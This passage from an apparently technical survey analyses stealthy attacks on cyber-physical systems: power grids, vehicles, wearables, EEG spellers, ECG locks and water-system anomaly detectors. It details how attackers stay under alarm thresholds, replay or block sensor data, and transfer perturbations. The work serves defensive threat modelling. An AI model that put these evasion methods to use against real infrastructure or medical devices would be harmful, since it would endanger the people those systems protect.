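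*A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) tested an attack of this kind on real control-centre software. *Cyber security analysis of state estimators in electric power systems* had already analysed an attacker with an inaccurate model, but did not test one on an actual system. The software used nonlinear equations, whereas the attacker used a linear approximation that ignored the grid's current operating conditions. To falsify the power flow on one line, the attacker altered seven measurements from five substations.

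The attack changed that flow by 150 megawatts, more than half the line's nominal 260, without triggering the bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the software could no longer calculate an estimate. An attack that altered only the target measurement went unnoticed at 20 megawatts, but the software caught it above 30. An operator could still see signs of the 150-megawatt attack, because the part of the software that predicts the consequences of equipment failures issued 27 warnings instead of the usual two.

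Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad's attacker had the right form of equation with some wrong numbers, while Teixeira and colleagues' attacker had simplified equations but detailed knowledge of the network and its meters. Neither gap in the attacker's knowledge protected the grid much. The first result comes from simulations of a linear grid and the second from one target on one network, so neither gives a general detection rate. Still, neither study offers much support for relying on the secrecy of exact line parameters.

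### When the operator is uncertain too

The operator's model may also be wrong. Anand and colleagues sort studies into four cases by whether the operator and the attacker each know the process exactly or only within some range.

| | Attacker knows the process exactly | Attacker is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator knows the process exactly** | A worst-case attacker and an optimistic view of the operator; most studies assume this | An optimistic case, because the operator knows more |
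| **Operator is uncertain** | A worst-case attacker and a realistic operator | A realistic case for both |

If the attacker is uncertain about the process but the operator knows it exactly, the attack must stay hidden under every version of the process that the attacker considers possible. An attack that fits only the most likely version may be enough when the operator is also uncertain, because the operator may blame the remaining discrepancy on an inaccurate model.

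The four-sensor system shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether sensor 3 measures x_1 − x_2 or x_1 − 0.9x_2, and uses the first in the detector. In normal operation, x_2 ranges from 0 to 10. If the second is correct, unaltered readings could produce a residual of up to 0.58, so the operator has to set the alarm threshold at least that high to avoid repeated false alarms.

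Now suppose the first equation is true and the attacker believes the second. With the threshold at 0.58, this attacker can shift the estimate of x_2 by almost 10, its entire normal range, without raising an alarm. An operator who was sure of the first equation might need a threshold of only 0.1 to allow for noise, which would limit the same attacker, with the same knowledge, to a shift of 1.7.

A tester can account for an attacker's uncertainty about the process by trying one attack on many possible versions of it. In Anand and colleagues' method, the damage counts as zero whenever the alarm sounds. The tester can then report the average damage across the versions, or a high percentile if rare, severe failures matter more. The operator's uncertainty should be represented by a similar range of versions. Otherwise, the tester will assume a more sensitive detector than the operator can run.

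### Recordings instead of equations

An attacker may not need equations if recordings reveal the same relations. Suppose an attacker knows nothing about H but has recorded all four sensors at two moments, when the states were x and x′. Without noise, the difference between the two sets of readings is

Hx′ − Hx = H(x′ − x),

which is exactly the form of an invisible injection.

For example, the state (2, 1) gives the readings 2, 1, 1, 3 and the state (2, 4) gives 2, 4, −2, 6. The difference is 0, 3, −3, 3. An attacker who controls sensors 2, 3 and 4 can add any multiple of this difference to later readings and shift the apparent value of x_2 without being detected. The attacker never alters sensor 1 but had to observe it to know that its reading stayed the same.

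Noise in the recordings has much the same effect as errors in the equations. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack based on these two recordings typically produces a residual of about 0.054 for each unit of shift, close to the 0.058 for the attacker with a 10% error. Averaging 100 readings of each state reduces the residual to about 0.0054, close to the figure for a 1% error. The recordings must include the kind of change that the attacker wants to imitate, and they are no longer useful if someone recalibrates or moves a sensor.

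Vehicles are harder to attack this way because they are nonlinear and their detectors compare each reading with earlier ones. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, October 2026) presents an attack trained only on recordings of normal driving. The attacker doesn't know the vehicle's dynamics, how its software estimates the vehicle's state, or how the detector works.

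The other assumptions favor the attacker. The attacker can read and overwrite messages on the vehicle's internal network, knows how to decode them, and has long, clean recordings of attack-free operation. Conditions during the attack match those in the recordings. The attacker alters one sensor but reads the others in real time.

The attacker first trains a neural network to predict the compromised sensor's readings from its past values and from the other sensors. The difference between the prediction and the reading stands in for the detector's residual. In a simulated electric car, this substitute had a correlation of 0.97 with the true residual, which the attacker never saw. When the network had no memory, the correlation was only 0.25. The attacker then trains a second network to send readings as far from the truth as possible while keeping the substitute residual within its normal range.

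Small false readings can add up to a large error. In a linear version of the problem, ud din and colleagues prove that a constant offset in the residual can make the error grow without limit if the system has a quantity that accumulates, as a car's sideways position does when its heading is slightly off. If the system naturally returns to its previous state, the error levels off.

In the simulated car, the attacker falsified readings from the sensor that measures the car's sideways position. The car moved up to 2.51 metres off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside a corridor that allowed 0.9 metres on either side. A standard residual detector raised alarms on 0.7% of the readings during the attack, compared with 0.9% in normal driving.

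The study also tested five learned detectors, each set to flag 1% of normal samples. The two that monitored only the compromised sensor flagged 0.1% of the attack samples. The three that compared several sensors flagged 23% to 28%, and two of those had trained on labelled examples of this attack. Ud din and colleagues count all five as evaded because even the best missed most attack samples. However, an operator who tracked the alarm rate of the three multi-sensor detectors would see it rise to about 25 times its normal level.

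The attack also worked on a real-time truck simulator connected to a physical data network. It changed the truck's speed by up to 7.7 km/h from normal while the detector's alarm rate stayed at its usual level. The method produced plausible false readings on recordings from a real heavy vehicle, but no controller was responding to those readings, so that test couldn't measure physical effects.

For both the car and the truck simulator, the attack trained on recordings from the system it later attacked. The tests don't cover changes in load, tyres or weather between the recording and the attack. The attacker also set its own limit on the residual at the 99th percentile of normal values, and the detectors used the same 1% false-alarm rate, which a real attacker would have to guess.

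"Model-free" therefore describes only one entry in the threat model, because this attacker observes almost everything. When the researchers removed the other sensors' readings from the attacker's inputs, the attack remained hidden, but its peak effect fell from 2.51 to 0.83 metres, within the 0.9-metre limit. Encrypting the other sensors' messages might have kept the car in its lane, even with the attacker still controlling the same sensor.

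## Choosing what the attacker knows about the person being measured

The attacks on the simulated car and truck used earlier recordings of the target vehicle. The equivalent for a wearable is a recording of the wearer, but an attacker may have only recordings of other people. An attacker may not need to know anything about the wearer to disrupt an activity recogniser, but needs data about the wearer's body to pass as them.

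### Three levels of subject knowledge

People walk, sit and run in slightly different ways, and sensors record the differences. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) point out in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* that a model trained on those readings learns some patterns that everybody shares and others that are specific to the people in its training data.

*Comparing Person-Specific and Independent Models on Subject-Dependent and Independent Human Activity Recognition* (Scheurer, Tedesco and colleagues, 2020) compares activity recognisers trained on one person with recognisers trained on many, using eight datasets of four to 17 people each. The single-person models performed 43.5% better for people in the training data, but the general models performed 55.9% better for people outside it. Much of what a model learns from one person therefore doesn't apply to another, and the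 same may be true of an attack designed on one person.

An attacker's knowledge of the target can be at one of three levels.

| What the attacker has | Example | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own recordings | A week of readings from the wearer's devices | What the target is doing at the moment of attack |
| The target's data from another device or setting | A heart recording made at a clinic | How the target's own device would have recorded the same signal |
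| Only other people's data | A public dataset, or the attacker's own movements | The target's individual patterns |

### A study of transfer between wearables

The most direct evidence on wearables comes from Sah and Ghasemzadeh's 2020 study, which they revised for a journal in 2024. They used three sets of recordings.

| Recordings | People | Activities | Where people wore the devices | Windows |
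|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Waist phone | 30 | 6 | On the waist, in a laboratory | 10,299 |
| Three devices | 10 | 12 | Chest, right wrist and left ankle | 5,133 |
| Daily life | 7 | 6 | Wherever they liked | 16,434 |

They used only the accelerometers, cut the data into windows of 2.56 seconds and scaled every reading to lie between −1 and 1. In each test, they designed attacks on a source model and tried them on a target model. Their perturbation budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the largest allowed an attacker to move each reading by up to 45% of the full range.

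They tried five attack methods. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest. The basic iterative method takes 50 smaller steps, and the momentum method also takes 50 but carries part of each step's direction into the next. The saliency-map method changes the few inputs that most influence the output, and the Carlini-Wagner method searches for the smallest change that works.

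In the easiest test for the attacker, Sah and Ghasemzadeh kept the dataset the same and changed only the type of model. They designed attacks on a neural network and tried them on five other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees and support vector machines. The table shows the range of success rates for the momentum method at a budget of 0.5.

| Recordings | Any wrong activity | "Sitting" |
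|---|---:|---:|
| Waist phone | 85–90% | 21–69% |
| Three devices | 79–86% | 1–77% |
| Daily life | 57–83% | 1–27% |

These classifiers used 45 statistics computed from each window, and the attacks changed those statistics directly. A real attacker would have to change the readings, and there may be no set of readings that produces the altered statistics. The figures therefore likely overstate what a real attacker could achieve.

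### Changing the people, the position and the dataset

For the remaining tests, the source and target models were neural networks of the same design that took raw readings. To test transfer between people, Sah and Ghasemzadeh randomly divided the people in each dataset into two groups and trained one model on each group. They then used the three-device recordings to test transfer between positions on the body, and later tested transfer between whole datasets. The second column below shows how well the target model recognised the source's data before any attack.

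| Source → target | Accuracy of target model on source data | Best untargeted success | Best targeted success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waist phone: one group → other group | 62% | High | Failed |
| Three devices: one group → other group | 81% | High | Low |
| Daily life: three people → other four | 34% | Lower | 0% |
| Chest → ankle | 19% | About 40% | Almost 0% |
| Wrist → chest | 24% | Over 90% | About 80% |
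| Ankle → wrist | 20% | 98% | 0% |
| Waist phone → three devices | Not reported | 40.2% | 0% |
| Three devices → daily life | Not reported | 40.0% | 0% |
| Daily life → waist phone | Not reported | 82.5% | 11.7% |

Attacks meant to make a model predict any wrong activity usually also worked on a model trained on other people, but attacks meant to make it predict a particular activity did not. Sah and Ghasemzadeh call targeted transfer between people unsuccessful in their results but later describe it as fair. They split each dataset randomly only once, so a different split might have given somewhat different results.

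A toy model shows why a specific wrong answer is harder to transfer between models than just any wrong answer. Suppose a recogniser uses only the strength of movement. Trained on one group, it outputs "sitting" below 2, "walking" from 2 to 5 and "running" above 5. Trained on a more vigorous group, its boundaries are 3 and 7 instead. An attacker who has only the first model and raises a sitting window from 1 to 6 makes both models wrong, but the first outputs "running" and the second outputs "walking". To get "walking" with the smallest change, the attacker would stop just above 2, where the second model still outputs "sitting". Raising the window to 4 would make both models output "walking".

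The toy model also suggests that the Carlini-Wagner method did badly because a change that only just crosses one model's boundary may not reach another's. In the test from daily life to waist phone, the method fooled its source model every time but the target at most 6% of the time. The single-step method, which moves nearly every reading by the whole budget, fooled the target 82.5% of the time at the largest budget.

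The size of the changes may partly explain that 82.5%. Sah and Ghasemzadeh don't report a test with random changes of the same size, so it isn't clear how much the attack's design contributed. From the waist phone to the three devices, no method succeeded more than 1% of the time at budgets of 0.1 or 0.25, and only the largest budget produced the 40%.

The 11.7% targeted success rate is weak evidence of transfer, since guessing evenly among six activities would succeed 16.7% of the time. At the smallest budget, the single-step method also made the target model output the chosen activity 11.5% of the time, but it did so only 0.4% of the time on the source model, which the attack was designed for. Its success on the target model was therefore probably due to chance.

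### What counts as success

The two versions of the study define success differently but report the same figures. The 2020 version counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the target model's answer is wrong. The 2024 version leaves out windows that the target model got wrong without an attack.

The results fit the 2024 definition better. The ankle model misclassified 81% of the unaltered chest windows, so under the 2020 definition the attack's success rate would have started at about 81%, but the reported rates were between 0% and 40%. Under the 2024 definition, however, the chest-to-ankle figures describe only the 19% of windows that the ankle model classified correctly before they were altered.

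The altered windows also appear to come from the source's recordings. If so, the attacker in the test between people sends an altered recording of someone else, whereas the ankle attacker described earlier changes the victim's own live readings. The test shows what happens when the model has learned from different people, but it doesn't isolate what an attacker gains from knowing the victim.

### Does similar data explain transfer?

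To explain their results, Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same fragile features, so an attack on one works on the other. They measure this overlap by the target model's accuracy on the source model's data, and report that the success rate of targeted attacks rises in proportion to it.

Their own figures include clear exceptions. Between the two groups who wore three devices, accuracy was 81%, but targeted attacks did poorly. From wrist to chest, accuracy was only 24%, but targeted attacks reached about 80%. The three pairs of body positions had almost the same accuracy, between 19% and 24%, yet only wrist to chest allowed targeted attacks.

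They suggest that the attack transferred well from wrist to chest because the two are close together on the body. They tested only three pairs, each in one direction, so it is hard to tell whether this is the reason. The chest model might tend to output "sitting", the target activity, whenever it receives heavily altered data. Repeating the test from chest to wrist, and with several target activities, would help separate these explanations.

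Accuracy on unaltered data may also be the wrong measure, because two models can both recognise walking and still respond differently to a small change in the readings. The gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues used compares those responses directly, so it would be a better test of the overlap explanation.

A more recent experiment on the three-device recordings also found limited transfer between sensors. Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, altered one sensor at a time and produced the attacker's chosen activity 96% of the time. Attacks designed for one sensor worked on another only 28% to 42% of the time, though this is still well above the 8% expected from guessing among twelve activities.

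### Brain signals that differ between people

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Some people with severe disabilities type with EEG systems called spellers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked two kinds of speller in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), one of which depends much more on the individual user than the other.

A P300 speller flashes the rows and columns of a grid of letters. When the user's chosen letter flashes, the brain produces a characteristic response about a quarter to half a second later. The speller learns to detect that response by training on the user's own recordings. In a steady-state speller, every letter flickers at its own frequency, and the user's brain activity follows the frequency of the letter they are looking at. The speller compares that activity with reference waves at each frequency, which are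 the same for every user.

For each kind, the researchers used a person's recordings to prepare a fixed perturbation that would make the speller type a letter the attacker chose. They then tried it on new recordings from the same person, on a different type of model for the same person, and on other people's spellers.

| Where the researchers tried the perturbation | P300 speller, eight patients | Steady-state speller, eight people |
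|---|---:|---:|
| Same person, same model | 55% on average (3–100%) | 80% on average (17–100%) |
| Same person, different model | 38% on average (4–100%) | 97% on average (90–100%) |
| Another person | Almost never worked | Usually worked |

For the P300 speller, changing the person did more to stop the attack than changing the model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the alternative model kept the same first stage of processing. The last row also changed both the person and the trained model, since the other person's speller was trained on that person's data.

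Zhang and colleagues do not explain the poor transfer between P300 users. A likely reason is that each P300 speller is fitted to its user, while the steady-state speller looks for frequencies set by the screen. An attacker who adds a little of the right frequency can push anybody's signal towards the same letter. Where a system relies on something set by the equipment, data from one person may be enough to attack another.

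The attacks on the steady-state speller also needed little data. Each perturbation came from 40 six-second recordings, four minutes in total. But the researchers chose the eight people with the best typing accuracy out of 35, so the averages may not apply to users whose signals are less clear. Even among those eight, one person's speller typed the attacker's letter only 17% of the time with the original model.

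Timing also mattered for the P300 attack, which quickly lost its effect when the perturbation was out of step with the flashes. The steady-state attack tolerated delays. An attacker with many recordings of a P300 user could still fail without knowing when each flash occurs.

### Using a public EEG model

An attacker who lacks knowledge of the person may be able to use a public model to make up for it. Researchers now release large EEG encoders, which are networks trained on many people's recordings to turn a signal into a compact list of features. A clinic or company can build its own private classifier on top of one of these encoders.

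*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) studies an untargeted attack by someone who has the public encoder but cannot see or query the private classifier. The attacker also has 20 labelled recordings of each class, such as imagined left-hand movement. The attacker encodes these recordings as features and averages them within each class to get a typical point. The attacker then alters a new recording so that its features move away from the point for its true class and towards those of the other classes.

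In some tests, the 20 recordings came from the person under attack, and in others they came from different people. The table shows how many percentage points the attack removed from accuracy, weighting every class equally and averaging over six private models for each task.

| Task | Recordings from the target | Recordings from other people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four imagined movements | 36 | 20 |
| Three emotions | 31 | 13 |
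| Seizure or no seizure | 16 | 21 |

Losses were larger on two tasks, but not on seizure detection, when the attacker had the target's own recordings rather than other people's. The table can't show how much the attacker's data contributed, because the private model had also learned from the target in the first case and from other people in the second. To isolate the effect, a tester would have to attack the same model twice and change only the recordings given to the attacker.

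Cong and colleagues also gave the attacker recordings of a single outsider from another dataset, made with different equipment. On the imagined movements, accuracy fell by 17 points on average, compared with 20 points when the attacker had recordings of other people in the same dataset as the person being measured. But the attacker had 74 recordings per class from the outsider and only 20 per class from the people in the same dataset. With 100 per class from those people, accuracy fell by 30 points. With equal numbers of recordings, using the outsider would probably reduce the loss by more than three points.

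Whether the private model's owner had retrained the encoder mattered more than whose recordings the attacker had. Across the three tasks, attackers with the target's data removed 28 points and those with other people's data removed 18. The average loss was 14 points when the owner had retrained the encoder as well as adding a classifier, compared with 32 when the owner had left the encoder unchanged.

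Random noise hardly affected most of these models, so the size of the changes alone does not explain the losses. But the attacker could alter every channel, see the whole recording before changing any of it, and use the correct class as the starting point. The results show that an attacker can cause errors without data from the target if it has this much observation and control.

### Hearts as passwords

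A system that identifies people has to tell them apart, whereas an activity recogniser has to accept anybody's walking as walking. A lock that opens for one person's heartbeat has to reject everyone else's, so an attacker can't open it with an ordinary recording of another person.

In *Broken Hearted*, Eberz, Paoletti and colleagues (2017) tested attacks on a commercial wristband that recognised its wearer from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Replaying the user's own ECG to the band succeeded 81% of the time. The attacker didn't need to know how the band made its decision, because the band already accepted that signal.

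The researchers then considered an attacker whose recording came from a different device, such as a monitor at a doctor's surgery. They collected data from 41 people and five devices and found that the shape of an ECG depends greatly on the device. *How to Attack ECG Biometrics* (Eberz, 2017) shows visibly different waveforms from the band and a medical monitor. A recording from one device therefore can't easily be used to fool another.

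Eberz and colleagues got around this by using half of their data to learn a conversion between devices, which makes a recording resemble one from the band. The conversion describes the devices rather than the target, so an attacker could in principle learn it from other people's data and apply it to a single recording of the target. Other people's data is then useful even for impersonation, but only when combined with some data from the target.

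*On the vulnerability of ECG verification to online presentation* (2017) describes another attack, which uses functions that transform anyone's ECG into a close match for a particular user's. When the attacker had time to prepare the signal, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time against one family of verification methods and 94.2% of the time against a second, which measures landmarks such as the peaks of each beat. Converting the signal as it arrived reduced success by 5.65% against the first family and hardly at all against the second.

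This attacker can use somebody else's ECG instead of replaying the target's, but still needs knowledge of the target because the transformation has to make that ECG resemble the target's. The success rates aren't directly comparable with the 81% for the wristband, because the attacks were on different systems.

An attacker with a short ECG recording of the target might find more of the target's recordings in a medical dataset with names removed. Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets* reports research finding that someone with a little extra data can match raw, unnamed ECG recordings across datasets or back to a person, because the patterns stay distinctive over time.

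A heartbeat also makes a poor secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard that a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract. The wearer can't replace their heart, and any device that records an ECG extracts the pattern.

### Which goals need the target's own data

An attacker who controls every channel could make the system report a chosen activity without the wearer's data, by sending a recording of somebody else doing that activity. Sah and Ghasemzadeh observe that any good recogniser would accept a signal with the right characteristics. The failure of targeted attacks between people does not rule this out, because those attacks started from another activity and stayed within a perturbation budget.

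Their accuracy figures give a rough idea of how well this would work, because the attack succeeds more often when the recogniser works better on strangers. The model trained on one group of three-device wearers correctly recognised 81% of the other group's unaltered windows. An attacker from the other group who sent those windows would have got the intended activity about 81% of the time, averaged over activities, without designing any perturbation. The equivalent rates are 62% for the waist phones and 34% for the daily-life recordings.

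Fitting the recogniser to its wearer should make strangers' recordings less useful to an attacker. Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend this defence but didn't test it. Scheurer and colleagues found that models trained on one person did much worse on others, and P300 attacks failed when carried over from one user to another. Both results support the idea. But the fitting also makes the wearer's own recordings more useful to an attacker. P300 attacks that used the patient's own data worked more than half the time on average.

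An attack is harder when the attacker controls only some channels, because the replaced channels have to outweigh the unaltered ones. The ankle attacker succeeded less often when it had to estimate the chest and wrist readings from other people's data, though some target activities remained easy to reach.

The table gives the least subject knowledge that has been enough, or should be enough, for each goal.

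| Goal | Subject knowledge needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong output | Other people's data | A large enough budget and a reasonably similar model |
| A chosen output, replacing every channel | Other people's data | The model works well for strangers |
| A chosen output, with small changes or few channels | Depends on the system; the target's own data for the P300 speller | How far the model relies on individual patterns |
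| Impersonation | Some data from the target, possibly from another device | The attacker can convert between devices |

Gait recognition should belong in the last row, because a gait lock also has to reject other people's walking. Gait data may be easier to collect, since an attacker could film the target from a distance, but the attacker would have to convert the video into the readings a worn sensor produces.

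A threat model that gives the attacker recordings of the target should specify the amount of data, the device that recorded it and the activities it covers. Four minutes of data was enough against the steady-state speller, while an ECG from the wrong device had to be converted before it was useful. The threat model should also specify whether the model under attack was trained on the target's data, because that affects how useful the recordings are.

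## What the attacker must know to avoid an alarm

The ankle attacker on the threat-model form faced no detector and only had to fool the recogniser. If the server also ran a detector, the attacker would need readings that fool the recogniser and still look normal to the detector. The difficulty depends on what the detector checks and how much the attacker knows about it.

### How detectors raise an alarm

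A residual test turns the residual r_k at step k into a single score,

q_k = r_kᵀΣ⁻¹r_k

and raises an alarm if q_k > τ. The matrix Σ describes how the residuals normally vary, so a given error counts for less on a noisy channel. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, q_k follows a chi-squared distribution, and an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, τ is 7.81 if the sensor reports three numbers and 12.59 if it reports six. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, use these thresholds for a simulated drone's laser scanner and satellite receiver.

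A test that looks at one moment at a time can miss a small error that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. For a single scaled residual r_k, it is

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + |r_k| − b),

with an alarm if S_k > τ. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so S_k usually stays near zero and climbs only when residuals remain large.

A neural network can replace the equations. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, here the readings from normal operation. It learns how the channels fit together and therefore reproduces abnormal readings less accurately. If s_i is the reading on channel i and o_i is the network's reproduction of it, the detector computes

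ε = (1/n) Σ (s_i − o_i)²

over all n channels and raises an alarm if ε > θ. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector of this kind. Its designers had set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data, and the detector averaged ε over several time steps to reduce false alarms.

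### Stealth as a constraint

An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm has to solve a constrained problem:

maximise h(b) subject to q(b) ≤ τ,

where b holds the changes to the compromised channels, h(b) is the harm they cause and q(b) is the detector's score. The attacker needs to know q to tell which changes are safe, and τ to tell how large they can be.

Suppose an attacker can set a scaled residual exactly, and the harm is the sum of the residuals over 100 steps. If the detector raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds 3, the attacker can send 3 every time and reach 300. If the detector is a CUSUM with b = 1 and τ = 5, the same attack sets off the alarm at the third step, and the attacker can reach at most 105 without an alarm. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is running can still reach 105 under either by sending 3, 3, 2 and then 1 at every later step. That is the maximum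 under the CUSUM, but almost two-thirds less than the attacker could reach under the simpler test.

The alarm threshold is often easier to guess than the detection method. Defenders usually set it to give a certain false-alarm rate, so an attacker with recordings of normal operation can estimate it. But staying below the threshold at every step can reveal the attack. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise about 50 false alarms in 1,000 normal steps, and an operator who counts alarms would notice if they stopped.

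Ud din and colleagues point out that ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for road vehicles, rates an attack's feasibility by the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. Studies that give the attacker the exact process model, noise levels and threshold implicitly assume that the attacker scores high on all three.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, calculate how little evidence an attack must give the detector for each unit of harm. For small changes b to the compromised channels, the residual changes by Jb and the harm by uᵀb, where J and u contain the slopes of the detector and the downstream model. The margin is

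Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ over all b with uᵀb = 1.

If Γ = 0, some small harmful change barely affects the residual. For a learned model, this change is the equivalent of the undetectable injection Hc in a power grid.

They tested the idea on recordings from a 17-channel hydraulic rig, where models estimated the condition of four components. The detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. They then paired each component with sets of one to four compromised channels and found a blind spot (Γ = 0) in 64.7% of the pairs. This detector condensed 85 features into eight residuals, whereas a version that kept all 85 had no such blind spots. A blind spot doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because Γ describes only small changes and a real attack may need large ones.

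To mislead the model while limiting alarms, the attacker had to know about both the model and the detector. Attacks that followed only the model's gradient triggered alarms 97.9% of the time. Attacks that followed the detector's least sensitive direction triggered alarms 36.5% of the time, but made the model report a component as healthier than it was in only 5% to 7% of cases. Attacks that accounted for both triggered alarms 49.2% of the time and caused this error in 12% to 17% of cases.

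In tests by Chebolu and colleagues, approximate knowledge of the model and detector was often enough. The median harm was 0.155 on a standardised scale with exact copies of both, 0.058 to 0.156 with surrogates of the same design, and 0.089 with a surrogate of a different design. The change in the real detector's residual stayed tiny throughout, but they calculated it using a linear approximation and did not count alarms in this test.

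### Hiding an attack on a water system

Erba and colleagues studied an attacker who is already tampering with a water system, for example by switching pumps, and alters the sensor readings to hide it. They used a simulated network with 43 sensors and a real testbed with 82. Before any concealment, the detector's recall (the share of time steps under attack that it flagged) was 60% in the simulated network and 68% in the testbed.

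The white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters and threshold, and can test readings on an exact copy of it. The attack repeatedly adjusts whichever reading the detector reconstructs least accurately, keeping it within that sensor's normal range. The black-box attacker knows only that the detector reconstructs readings with a neural network. This attacker trains an autoencoder on recordings of normal operation and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal. Neither attacker queries the real detector, since a failed attempt could raise the alarm. A third attacker replays old readings.

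They also varied which sensors the attacker could read and alter.

| Attacker | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All sensors | All sensors |
| Partially constrained | All sensors | Some sensors |
| Fully constrained | Some sensors | The same sensors |

The next table gives the detector's recall against unconstrained and partially constrained attackers. Lower figures mean better concealment.

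| System | Sensors altered | White-box | Black-box | Replay |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real (0.68 without concealment) | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| | 30 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| | 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| | 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| | Those on one controller | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Simulated (0.60 without concealment) | All 43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| | 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| | 4 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
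| | Those on one controller | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Altering only four of 82 sensors was enough for the fall from 0.68 to 0.12, but that attacker had an exact copy of the detector, read all 82 sensors and had an ideal choice of four. For each act of tampering, the researchers picked the sensors that the unconstrained attack had changed most often. A real attacker would be more likely to control whichever sensors share a controller. The white-box attack also reached 0.12 in that case, though many more than four sensors may be connected to one controller.

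With a recall of 0.12, the detector still raises an alarm in about one in eight of the time steps under attack, so an operator who investigated every alarm might catch the attacker. By the definition used here, the attack is only partly stealthy.

Concealment was harder but still possible when the black-box attacker could not read every sensor. When the attacker controlled one controller's sensors and could read only those, the detector's recall was 0.39 in the simulated network and 0.45 in the real one. When the attacker could read every sensor, recall was 0.34 and 0.36, respectively.

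The black-box attacker also needed little recorded data from the simulated network. When it trained on 5% of the normal data instead of all of it, the detector's recall rose only from 0.14 to 0.22. For the real system, Erba and colleagues report both 0.24 and 0.50 as the result with 5% of the data, so the effect there is unclear.

The black-box attack worked on detectors it wasn't built for. With all 43 sensors under the attacker's control, it reduced the recall of two other neural-network designs from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18. In a live trial on the testbed, where the attacker also controlled every sensor, the detector noticed four of five acts of tampering when they were not concealed, and none when the white-box or black-box attack hid them.

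*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a similar result from a different water system. Zizzo and colleagues found that hiding an attack on a treatment plant from a neural-network detector took an average of 2.87 out of 12 sensors. That is about a quarter, compared with a twentieth in the best case above.

### Why replay raised more alarms

Replay was a strong attack, as researchers often assume, when the attacker replayed every sensor. It matched or beat the white-box attack on both systems without any knowledge of the detector. But replaying only 20 of the 43 simulated sensors made the attack easier to detect than leaving the readings unaltered, raising recall from 0.60 to 0.93.

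An attacker who replays old readings on only some sensors can trigger an alarm, because the replayed readings, though normal in themselves, contradict the live ones. Suppose two meters measure the flow in the same pipe, and a detector's autoencoder has learned to reproduce each reading as the average of the two. Tampering lowers the flow from 8 to 5. Both meters read 5, so the error is zero and the detector misses the attack. If the attacker replays an old reading of 8 on one meter, the average becomes 6.5 and the mean squared error rises to 2.25, which exposes the attack.

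Whether replay conceals an attack depends on which sensors the attacker replays as well as how many. In Erba and colleagues' tests on a real system, replaying between 15 and 60 sensors raised the detector's recall, but replaying ten or fewer, or 70, lowered it, in some cases substantially. In their simulated network, replaying the sensors on one controller lowered recall to 0.36, almost as far as the more sophisticated attacks did. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails to conceal an attack when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* repeats the figure. Given these results, a tester shouldn't treat 95% as a general limit.

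### Testing what a detector checks

In *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors that learn from data and evaded three. Even holding a sensor at a constant false value could reduce recall to zero. They extended the work to six detectors in *Assessing Model-Free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022).

The later study uses simple attacks to find out what each detector checks. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) describes three kinds of consistency and an attack that breaks each.

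| Consistency | What a detector should compare | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Sensors with one another at the same moment | Replaying recordings on some sensors |
| Temporal | Each reading with earlier ones | Replaying recordings of all sensors in shuffled order |
| Statistical | Readings with their usual average and spread | Blocking updates, so the last reading stays in place |

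If an attack that breaks one kind of consistency goes undetected, the detector isn't checking that kind of consistency properly. For instance, one of the detectors processes each sensor separately, so it can't detect when two sensors contradict each other.

These attackers know nothing about the physical process or the detector, and never see its scores. An attacker who blocks updates doesn't need to read or write any data, because industrial equipment commonly keeps using the last value it received. Blocking data did little harm by itself on the four-tank rig, but here the attacker uses it to hide harm done in another way.

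The six detectors were generally vulnerable, and against each one, at least one of the simple attacks worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks. Those earlier attacks also worked surprisingly well against other kinds of detectors. Erba then combined several detectors into one that resisted every concealment attack tested, but none of those attacks used knowledge of the combination.

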